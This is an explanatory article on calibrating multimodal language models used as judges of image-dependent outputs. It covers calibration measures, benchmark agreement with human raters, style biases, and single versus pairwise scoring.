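# Calibrating multimodal language models as judges of image-dependent outputs

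## What does a multimodal judge do, and what does it mean for it to be calibrated?

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. Researchers and AI companies use such models to grade the output of other models, a practice they call MLLM-as-a-judge (for "multimodal large language model"). The model that does the grading is the judge, and the output it grades is the candidate. The practice grew out of using language models to grade text. It covers outputs that nobody can check without looking at an image, such as answers about a chart, captions, and images generated from a written prompt. A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives a hundred verdicts with 90% confidence each, about ninety of them should be right.

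*Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates captioning errors with a Pew Research Center chart of turnout in US midterm elections from 1986 to 2014. One caption for it reads "Asians have a turnout rate of 20.4% in 1990." The sentence is fluent, on topic and plausible, but the number is wrong, which Huang and colleagues call a value error. Suppose a user had asked what share of eligible Asian Americans voted in 1990, and a model had answered with this sentence. A judge grading the answer would receive the chart, the question and the answer, but usually no correct answer to compare it with.

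A judge's output depends on its prompt. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the judge is instructed to examine the image, assess the answer based on that examination, and finish with a whole-number score from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The judge returns a written analysis and a score. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so when it reaches the score it has a probability for each of "1" to "5". Some providers also disclose these probabilities. Two judges can both give a 4 even if one put nearly all its probability on "4" and the other split it between "3", "4" and "5".

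*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a verdict from LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small open model trained for evaluation, on a chart caption about casinos in the United States. The verdict was that the caption correctly reported a rise from just over 400 casinos in 2000 to over 500 in 2018, but that its remarks on what drove the growth had no direct support in the chart.

### Why developers use judges

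People can do this work, but they are slow, and the cost grows with every model and every question. The older automatic alternative is to compare the candidate with a human-written reference answer. BLEU, the best-known metric for this, counts the word sequences that the two texts share. An answer that matches the reference except for giving 12% where the chart shows 15% therefore loses little of the overlap, while a correct answer in different words scores lower. Laskar and colleagues add that BLEU does not capture the quality of open-ended explanations.

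More elaborate text metrics do not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues tried two, SummaC and QAFactEval, which compare the factual content of a caption with that of a reference caption. Their rank correlation with human judgments of factuality was between −0.01 and 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4V, which was given the chart, reached 0.16 to 0.22, which is better but still low. Factual errors were common, appearing in 974 of 1,187 captions from six captioning systems.

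Most judges score benchmarks, where their verdicts determine how models rank. Developers also use them to filter data, keeping only the outputs that pass. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of text judges, describes how misplaced confidence leads the filter to keep flawed outputs and discard good ones. A judge can also serve as a reward model, which means its judgments are used to train another model. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seeing Isn't Believing* that the model in training may then learn to repeat errors the judge misses.

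### Tasks and formats

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task. In an image-to-text task, the candidate is text that must agree with a given image, as in the turnout example. In a text-to-image task, the candidate is an image that must agree with a written prompt, and the judge looks for errors such as a red car that came out blue, a shadow that falls towards the light, or a shop sign that reads "COEFEE". In both tasks the verdict should depend on what the image shows, but Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges sometimes rewarded plausible text that the image contradicted.

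Judges work in three formats, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*:

- **Pointwise judging:** the judge scores each candidate alone, usually from 1 to 5.
- **Pairwise judging:** the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. Chen and colleagues also let it declare a tie.
- **Listwise judging**, or batch ranking: the judge puts three or more candidates in order in a single call. Chen and colleagues allowed no ties here.

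The prompt in any of these formats may include a reference answer, if one exists. The formats differ in reliability, cost, and what their output means. A score of 4 rates a single answer and can be compared with a human score. A ranking alone gives the order of the candidates but not how good the best one is, so calibration applies to it only if the judge also gives its confidence.

### Three meanings of calibration

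*Confidence calibration* concerns how sure the judge is of its verdicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Here Ŷ is the prediction, Y the truth and P̂ the stated confidence. Of all predictions made at confidence p, a share p should be correct. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim et al., 2025) applies this definition to GPT-4o as a judge of pairs of generated images. The truth is the image that people preferred, so a calibrated judge agrees with people on nine in ten of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence. If the stated confidence follows the real error rate, a developer can accept the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a person.

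*Score calibration* means that a judge uses the scoring scale as humans do. Among all the candidates the judge scored 4, for example, the human scores should average 4. For numerical outcomes, the usual check is to plot observed values against predicted ones and fit a line, as *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* describes for medicine. Chen and colleagues found that an early Gemini model gave scores around 4 and seldom a 1 or a 2, so a 4 from such a judge provides little information about the answer.

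Kumar and colleagues compared three judges' scores with a human annotator's on 5,717 answers. On the 641 answers that the annotator scored 1, LLaVA-Critic-7B was too high by an average of 1.73 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.89, and Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B by 1.98, which put its average score at about 3. On the answers that the annotator scored 5, all three were too low, by averages of 0.74 to 1.04 points. Some of this compression is unavoidable, because errors at either end of the scale can only go toward the middle and a single annotator's scores are noisy.

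*Average calibration* is the agreement between a judge's mean score over many outputs and the mean that people would give. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a guide for medical prediction models, call it "calibration-in-the-large" and assess it by comparing the average prediction with the overall rate of events. Phi-4 does well by this standard. Its scores over the whole set averaged only 0.08 points above the human ones, because it scored weak answers too high and strong answers too low, and these errors cancelled. The cancellation depends on the mix of weak and strong answers. On a set of mostly weak answers, Phi-4's average would be too high, and in a comparison of a weak model with a strong one, it would understate the difference.

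The same thing happens with verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect". In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, the judge and the human annotators each marked between 50% and 60% of outputs correct, yet they disagreed on 29% of them. A judge's averages can also be wrong for only one kind of material. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace tasks, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge with human raters on 24 text and 24 visual pieces of work. People rated the visual work well above the text, at 0.666 against 0.476. Sonnet rated the two about equally, at 0.492 and 0.504. The samples are small, but a developer who relied on Sonnet's averages would have missed the large difference in the human ratings.

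### Measuring miscalibration

Confidence calibration has the most settled measures. Guo and colleagues sort n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by stated confidence. For each bin they compute the accuracy, acc, and the mean confidence, conf. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any single bin, which matters where one badly overconfident region could do harm. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, where oᵢ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

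Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for all three. Suppose that a judge gives 200 verdicts at two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The judge is right 130 times out of 200, an accuracy of 65%. Its ECE is half of 0.20 plus half of 0, or 0.10, and its maximum calibration error is 0.20. Its Brier score is 0.245. All the miscalibration is in the upper row, among the verdicts a developer would be most inclined to accept without review. Replacing each 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.225, but accuracy stays at 65% because no verdict changes.

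A judge that assigned a confidence of 0.65 to every one of these verdicts would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which verdicts to review. Its Brier score would be only slightly worse than the corrected judge's, at 0.2275 against 0.225.

Which of two judges is better can also depend on the measure. When Slyman and colleagues combined GPT-4o's verdicts over ten wordings of the same instruction, a plain average gave an ECE of 0.142 and a maximum error of 0.250. An existing method that weights the wordings lowered the ECE to 0.114 but raised the maximum error to 0.285. All such figures need enough data, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. The 200 verdicts in the table, only 70 of them wrong, would be too few by that standard.

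### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to tell better candidates from worse ones, whatever numbers the judge attaches to them. A common measure is the C-statistic, also called the area under the ROC curve or AUC, which *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains as a share of pairs. For a judge, it is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer got the higher number. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Research on text judges has dealt mainly with agreement, ranking and bias, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats confidence as a separate measurement problem.

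Two hypothetical judges show how much discrimination and calibration can differ. Each states the probability that an answer is right, for 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Judge A gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one. Its C-statistic is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.455 because none of the answers it rated at 0.90 were right. Judge B gives 0.5 to every answer, so its ECE is 0 and its C-statistic is 0.5. Judge B also has the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.405. Judge A is still more useful, because a few labelled answers would reveal that a cut-off at 0.95 separates right answers from wrong ones without error, while no adjustment to judge B's scores could tell them apart.

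Real judges show a milder form of judge A's fault. Of the three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation with human scores, 0.459. But it put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single score in 83% of cases, while its score matched the human one only 32% of the time. Noise in the human scores explains some of the gap between its confidence and its agreement with humans, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Guo and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but much more overconfident. Calibration can improve without any change in accuracy, because some corrections change a model's probabilities but not its decisions. Temperature scaling, which rescales a classifier's raw outputs by a single factor, improves calibration in this way, according to *Revisiting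 the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

Whether a judge's calibration or its ranking of answers matters more depends on how its scores are used. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of cardiovascular risk with nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. The second overestimated risk, and at the usual treatment threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men, against 110 for the first. A data filter with a fixed pass mark is also sensitive to overestimation. If a judge scores every answer one point too high, a filter that keeps answers scored 4 or more will keep answers that deserve a 3. Some reward training is less sensitive to a constant error. In group relative policy optimization, which Park and colleagues use, the model being trained writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides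 by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes a constant extra point, but a wrong answer that the judge scores above a right one still earns the larger reward.

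## How often do judges agree with people, and what does that figure leave out?

Most tests of multimodal judges use pairs of outputs, although *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces MR²Bench, which has full human rankings of eight answers. Each pair comes with a prompt and a label marking one output as better, either because people preferred it or because its answer matches a known solution. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the marked output, so random guessing scores about 50%. On a large benchmark from December 2025, the best judge reached 76%, and judges tested on it in 2026 have scored only slightly higher.

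### Multimodal RewardBench 2

For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: generating an image from a prompt, editing an image, producing a mixed sequence of text and images, and reasoning about images. The outputs came from 23 models and agents. For the first three tasks, nine judges compared each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded pairs as too easy if at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the outputs in each remaining pair. For reasoning, annotators checked responses one at a time, and each pair combines a response that has a correct answer and sound reasoning with one that has a wrong answer or flawed reasoning.

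Hu and colleagues ran 15 judges on every pair twice, swapping the order, and counted both verdicts. Five of them scored as follows, in percent:

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
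| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

Hu and colleagues report that people score over 90%. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks had used as their judge, scored close to chance on reasoning. Removing the easy pairs lowers all scores, and it may have lowered those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a little more than Gemini 3 Pro's, because they were among the nine judges used for the filtering. But the filtering cannot explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead, which is largest on reasoning, where there was no such filter.

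Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, reached an average of 77.0% with a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They trained it to describe the images and check each response's claims against its description before scoring. Without this training, it scored 58.5% in Hu and colleagues' tests. Written criteria also help. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own grading criteria, such as whether the text in a picture is legible and correctly spelled. For text-to-image pairs, Wizwand's leaderboard *Text-to-image preference evaluation on MM-RewardBench T2I 2* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1% without this method and 78.9% with it, and GPT-5 at 70.5% without it and 74.7% with it. None of these results covers a model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

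Agreement also depends on whether the candidates came from the same model. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time when the two images came from different models and 70.4% when both came from the same one. Ranking two models against each other is therefore easier for a judge than picking the best of several outputs from one model.

A judge's average agreement with people can hide a bias toward responses that include pictures. Some responses to the reasoning prompts contain pictures that the responding model made while working out its answer. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the better response had a picture and the worse one was only text, but 38.9% of the time when the text-only response was better. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points.

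### Other benchmarks

*MJ-Bench*, by Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), was an early test for judges of generated images, covering agreement with the prompt, safety, image quality and demographic bias. Many of its rejected images are damaged versions of good ones, for example blurred or with a distorted hand. GPT-4o was the best judge on average.

VL-RewardBench, another early benchmark, tests judges of answers about images. It has 1,247 pairs, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026). Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the strongest judges in the benchmark's original results were Gemini 1.5 Pro at 67.2% and GPT-4o at 65.8%. Small models trained as judges have since overtaken them. *BaseReward* (2025), built on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 82.2%.

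*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 15 combinations of text, images, video and audio, with 3,000 pairs and five judges. The judges did better on text about other media (understanding) than on generated media (generation). With a checklist for each item, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human verdict on 70.6% of the understanding pairs and 53.8% of the generation pairs. These figures allow ties as a third verdict, so guessing would match only about a third of the time. Without ties they rise to 84.1% and 70.0%, so comparing benchmarks requires knowing how each one treats ties. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have had an advantage, because it drafted the checklists from which people selected the final items. GPT-4o's agreement on generation pairs fell from 52.6% without a checklist to 30.3% with one.

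### High accuracy without the image

If the correct answer in a pair also tends to be the better written one, a judge can score well without checking the image. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of answers about charts, and the correct answer is the more fluent one in 80 of them. A judge that ignores the charts and always picks the more fluent answer scores 80%. It would beat a judge that reads the charts and is right 75% of the time, whether or not the correct answer is more fluent. But the first judge would get the other 20 pairs wrong, and those are the pairs where a developer most needs it to check the chart. In one such pair, a fluent answer might give a false turnout figure and a clumsy answer the true one.

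Kumar, Feng and Tang call it visual grounding failure when a judge's accuracy is above chance but its scores would be about the same without the images. They attribute this failure to features of the text, such as fluency, length and formatting, that correlate with quality in the training data.

One part of *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), an older benchmark of 5,211 pairs on which the best judges reached 72%, shows how much such a feature can distort a score. Li and colleagues tested small scoring modules they had trained on top of Qwen3-VL models. On the safety and bias pairs, the module for the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8%, and the one for the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the opposite preferences about length that the two modules had learned. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark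 and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) left the safety pairs out of their tests because the marked answer was always "Unclear". That would explain why a judge could get nearly all of them right or wrong because of a length preference. The smaller model's module scored higher overall, 70.8% against 65.9%, but lower on the five other categories, 60.2% against 65.8%.

Chen, Yao and colleagues built M-JudgeBench to separate correctness from style. Its 3,712 pairs take their labels from known answers and not from preferences. Some pairs set a long response against a short one, with the correct answer sometimes in the long response and sometimes in the short one. Others set a bare correct answer, with no reasoning, against a full explanation that reaches a wrong answer. In a third group both final answers are correct, but one response contains an error in its reasoning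 that Chen, Yao and colleagues had a model insert. Some results, in percent:

| Judge | Long response correct | Short response correct | Bare answer correct | Inserted visual error | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5 | 61.2 | 23.3 | 99.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 72.0 | 47.4 | 20.6 | 96.8 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 33.5 | 4.4 | 93.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.3 | 76.9 | 3.5 | 89.1 | 50.0 |

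GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B have almost the same overall score, but GPT-4.1 favours long responses and Qwen3-VL-4B favours short ones. Neither model is guessing, even though both score near 50%. The bare-answer pairs make up about a quarter of the benchmark, and GPT-4.1 would score 66% without them.

The bare-answer pairs are unusually hard, because Chen, Yao and colleagues drew them from questions that every model they sampled had failed to reason through correctly, and the judges probably could not solve many of them either. But a judge that could not tell which answer was right, and had no preference for explanations, would score about 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 4%, which means it almost always chose the answer with an explanation.

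The high scores on inserted visual errors are weaker evidence that judges check images. The questions were easy. A false statement inserted into otherwise sound reasoning may also clash with the text around it, so a judge could find some of these errors without looking at the image.

Training on preference pairs does not necessarily remove such weaknesses. UnifiedReward, an open judge trained this way, scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, ten points above GPT-4o's published result. But on M-JudgeBench it scored 48.0%, below GPT-4o's 49.6%. Chen, Yao and colleagues conclude that such judges have mostly overfitted to preference data.

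### The human ceiling

People score over 90% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but on pairs that Hu and colleagues selected for agreement. For the three generation tasks, annotators compared about 5,900 pairs. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, an average rating near the middle of the scale or a tied majority vote. They kept 3,000, on which annotators agreed 95.6% of the time. This filtering makes the labels cleaner, but neither the human figure nor the judges' scores apply to ordinary pairs of outputs, many of which are hard to rank.

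Without such selection, people agree much less. *AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for editing video and sound, had 13 annotators compare edited clips. Two people agreed on 71.1% of pairs, and the judge, Qwen3-Omni, agreed with a person on 67.0%. *AVENUE* treats these figures as support for using the judge.

The judge is further from the ceiling than those two numbers suggest, because two people's agreement with each other is not the most that a judge can achieve. Suppose that every pair has a majority view, and that each rater independently follows it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

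q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.711 gives a q of about 0.82. A judge that always gave the majority view would therefore agree with an individual rater 82% of the time, well above 71%. By the same calculation, Qwen3-Omni gives the majority view on about 76% of pairs. These figures are rough because real raters differ in skill and some pairs are harder than others. But *AVENUE*'s leave-one-out comparison, which sets each rater against the rest of the group, also shows a wider gap than before, with people scoring 79.2% and the judge 72.5%.

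Judges can also do better than individual people. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), which tests how well people and models assess AI-generated images, the best human rater scored 72.9% overall and Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.4%.

Some disagreement reflects differences in taste and background rather than error. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of judging across cultures, observes that researchers usually validate judges against aggregate human agreement without specifying whose preferences the aggregate represents. A judge can therefore match the average annotator but poorly predict what another group of users would choose.

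Agreement also needs a comparison with chance. The *Modality Maturity Index* reports Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge agreed with people on 71% of verdicts overall, but chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so π was only 0.41. For images, agreement was 66.5% and π was 0.28. For text, agreement was 70.9%, almost the same as overall, but π was lower, at 0.34.

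### Several criteria behind one label

A preference label does not record why people preferred a candidate. According to the supplement to the conference version of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), annotators rated each response on several points, including faithfulness to the instructions, image quality and the correctness of any text in the picture, but the label used to test judges comes only from their overall preference. When one image is both prettier and more faithful, a judge that picks it for its looks gets the same credit as a judge that picks it for its faithfulness.

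In *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or freedom from invented details. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 criterion-level labels. Xiong and colleagues favoured pairs in which the criteria conflict, for example because one response is more expressive and the other more accurate, so conflicts are more common in the benchmark than in ordinary use.

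Of the 25 models tested, the best, o4-mini, was right on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended pairs and 53.2% of the reasoning pairs. Most of the low open-ended score comes from errors adding up across criteria. The model's average accuracy on a single open-ended criterion was 69.7%, and each pair has about 3.3 criteria, so independent errors would leave it right on all of them about 30% of the time.

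Some judges also hardly respond to the criterion they are given. On open-ended pairs where two criteria favored different responses, UnifiedReward changed its choice with the criterion only 16.5% of the time. In the rest it picked the same response under both criteria, so its "accuracy" verdict was a verdict on general quality. By comparison, o4-mini changed its choice 64.6% of the time, but it chose correctly on both criteria in only 43.1% of cases, where guessing would give 25%.

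The best proprietary judge tended to be more accurate on criteria where human annotators agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine criteria.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several outputs, but the evidence is mixed on whether a judge's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it does this. Hu and colleagues measured seven judges' accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and had them choose among eight candidates on four other benchmarks. The correlation between the judges' accuracy and the quality of their choices was above 0.8 on every task. When GPT-5 chose among GPT-4o's outputs, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, rose from 32% to 45%.

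Li and colleagues found no such relation among their scoring modules. Two modules trained on different parts of the same data scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, excluding the safety pairs. On VL-RewardBench, the first was worse than the second at spotting invented details (72.0% against 78.4%) but better at reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%). A third module, trained on a captioning model's own verified successes and failures, scored lower on VL-RewardBench than the modules it was meant to improve on, but it was the one that reduced invented objects in the chosen captions, by 5.1 percentage points. The same automatic check for invented objects supplied its training labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

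The two findings are compatible. Hu and colleagues compared general-purpose models, whose scores probably reflect broad differences in ability, while Li and colleagues compared narrow reward models trained on different examples. A 15-point gap between two general-purpose models is therefore more informative than a two-point gap between reward models. Li and colleagues recommend testing how well each reward model picks the best outputs of the model it will be used on.

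## Is it more reliable to score answers singly or to compare them in pairs?

Multimodal judges identify the better of two outputs more reliably when they compare the two directly than when they score each one alone. This was true of GPT-4V in 2024 and of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 in April 2026. But when judges compare pairs, they often prefer one of two outputs that are equally good. Some of the advantage of comparing may come from the 1 to 5 scale usually used for single scores, which is so coarse that an answer with an error often gets the same score as the answer without it.

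### The 2024 benchmark

The comparison goes back to *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. Chen and colleagues collected 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets, including captions, charts and mathematics problems, and had six models write about 17,000 responses. They split the responses into separate groups for scoring, pairwise comparison and batch ranking. Six of the authors supplied the human labels.

Of the eleven judges, GPT-4V came closest to the human labels overall in every format. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.490. In pairwise comparisons, it matched the human verdict 63.6% of the time with ties included and 77.3% without them. For rankings, Chen and colleagues measured how many changes would turn the judge's order into the human one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, and GPT-4V averaged 0.361. They concluded that both scoring and ranking lagged well behind pairwise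 comparison.

A correlation and a percentage are not directly comparable, but a standard formula gives a rough conversion. If the judge's scores and the human scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the judge puts two randomly chosen answers in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of r = 0.490 corresponds to 66% accuracy in pairs, 11 points below GPT-4V's 77.3%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the 77.3% excludes pairs that people judged to be ties.

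Chen and colleagues also asked annotators whether they agreed with each of the judge's decisions, using the same question for every format. Annotators agreed with 69.9% of GPT-4V's scores, 79.3% of its pairwise verdicts and 62.1% of its rankings. For an early Gemini model, the figures were 67.7%, 72.4% and 46.9%.

The benchmark's consistency figures are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues repeated judgments six times and called a judgment consistent if more than half of the results were identical. GPT-4V was consistent on 61.1% of scores, 67.5% of pairs and 41.8% of rankings. But a judge that guessed at random among three verdicts (A, B or a tie) would be consistent 30% of the time, and one that guessed among five scores only 8% of the time. GPT-4V's slightly higher figure for pairs therefore doesn't show that it was steadier when comparing pairs. Gemini's gap, between 5.4% for scores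 and 54.7% for pairs, was too large to explain this way.

### Planted errors

Khan and colleagues tested judges on known errors instead of human preferences. Their benchmark, FOCUS, starts from good answers to 600 questions about images and good images for 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the answers to include an error and wrote instructions for editing the images, which Gemini 3 Pro Image carried out. One edit changed strawberries to raspberries in a description of a fruit stall, and another changed the word "Breathe", traced on a foggy window, to "Braethe". Human annotators checked every edited version and separated out the harmless edits, such as paraphrases. The benchmark has 4,089 edited outputs, of which 3,097 contain a real error and 992 are harmless.

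In single scoring, the judge scored the original and the edited version separately from 1 to 5, and Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed if the score stayed the same. In pairs, the judge saw both versions, once in each order, and could call them equal. Here an error counted as missed unless the judge picked the original alone. With a plain prompt, the judges missed these percentages of real errors:

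| Judge | Text, single | Text, pairs | Images, single | Images, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 13.1 | 46.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 15.7 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 22.8 | 53.1 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.6 | 14.3 | 54.8 | 32.8 |

Every judge missed fewer errors when comparing answers in pairs than when scoring them singly, by 15 to 28 points. Gemini missed the fewest, but it had written the original answers and planted the errors, which may have helped it.

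When judges scored text answers singly, they did worst on errors about what the image shows and on errors of cultural or contextual meaning. Comparing answers in pairs substantially reduced their failures on both. A likely reason is that the judge can see where two answers differ and check that detail against the image. In a single answer, "raspberries" is one plausible detail among many, but if an otherwise identical answer has "strawberries", the judge only has to check which fruit the image shows.

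Comparing images in pairs helped less with images that break physical laws, which were the hardest to judge in both formats. In one, a rainbow enters a glass prism and a white beam comes out, although the prompt asked for the reverse. This image and the correct one both contain everything the prompt mentions, so the judge has to reason about how a prism works.

### Smaller open judges

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, found the same advantage in much smaller models. They had each judge assess generated images, edited images and videos, first singly and then in pairs, and compared the results with human preferences. Accuracy on two of their five tests, in percent:

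| Judge | Generated images, single | Generated images, pairs | Edited images, single | Edited images, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 83.7 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 48.2 | 54.7 | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.7 | 61.9 | 53.4 | 75.0 |
| UnifiedReward (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 64.2 | 67.0 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

The first three judges, all general-purpose models, improved on both tests when they compared outputs in pairs. UnifiedReward, which was trained as a judge, gained little on generated images and did slightly worse on edited ones. Its training may already have given it some of the benefit that general-purpose models get from seeing two outputs together. GPT-5 reached 75.5% on the edited images when it scored them singly. Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash beat that score when they compared the images in pairs, and InternVL3.5-8B fell half a point short of it. Li, Qu and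 colleagues give no pairwise result for GPT-5 on this test.

Their consistency figures are more informative than those from 2024 because they converted single scores into preferences before comparing the formats. Qwen3-VL-8B judged each pair five times in each format, and they measured its agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On four sets of images, alpha was between 0.52 and 0.73 for single scores and between 0.66 and 0.86 for pairs.

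In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues compared two rankings of image-editing models with the ranking on LMArena, a public site where people vote between the outputs of two models. The ranking based on average single scores had a correlation of 0.36 with LMArena's, while the ranking based on pairwise wins and losses, calculated with the Elo system used in chess, had a correlation of 0.86. This is weaker evidence for pairs than it looks. Only seven models were ranked, so moving one a few places changes the correlation considerably. The two methods also used different judges, GPT-4.1 for the single scores and Qwen3-VL-8B for the pairwise verdicts, and most of the single scores came from earlier publications.

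Laskar and colleagues tested 13 open judges with 2 to 9 billion parameters on chart answers and captions by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Their results show that a judge can be good in one format and poor in the other. On captions that describe how a chart is built, LLaVA-Next-7B ranked third at comparing pairs, agreeing with the reference verdict 75.1% of the time, but its single scores differed from the reference scores by an average of 1.4 points. Qwen2-VL-7B was second-best at single scoring, with an average error of 0.6 points, but agreed with the reference verdict on only 57.6% of pairs. Because percentage agreement and average error can't be compared directly, the study doesn't show which format is more reliable.

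Most of these references came from two larger models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, rather than people. In a check of 100 responses, two human annotators differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B by an average of 0.81 points and from GPT-4o by 0.93. The best small judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, was only about half a point from the references, closer than the larger models were to the annotators. It is also from the same family as LLaVA-Critic-70B. LLaVA-Next-7B's agreement in pairwise comparisons is also doubtful, because swapping the two answers changed its choice 77% of the time.

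### Preferences between equal outputs

FOCUS's harmless edits show the cost of comparing in pairs. A good judge should give both versions the same score, or call them equal. The next table gives the percentage of harmless edits that had no effect on the judge's score or verdict, again with a plain prompt. Here higher is better:

| Judge | Text, single | Text, pairs | Images, single | Images, pairs |
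|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 14.6 | 54.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 18.3 | 62.7 | 28.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.1 | 12.8 | 64.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 20.3 |

Scoring answers singly was much steadier than comparing them in pairs, although about half of the harmless edits to text still changed the score. When comparing pairs, the judges usually preferred one version even though the prompt allowed ties.

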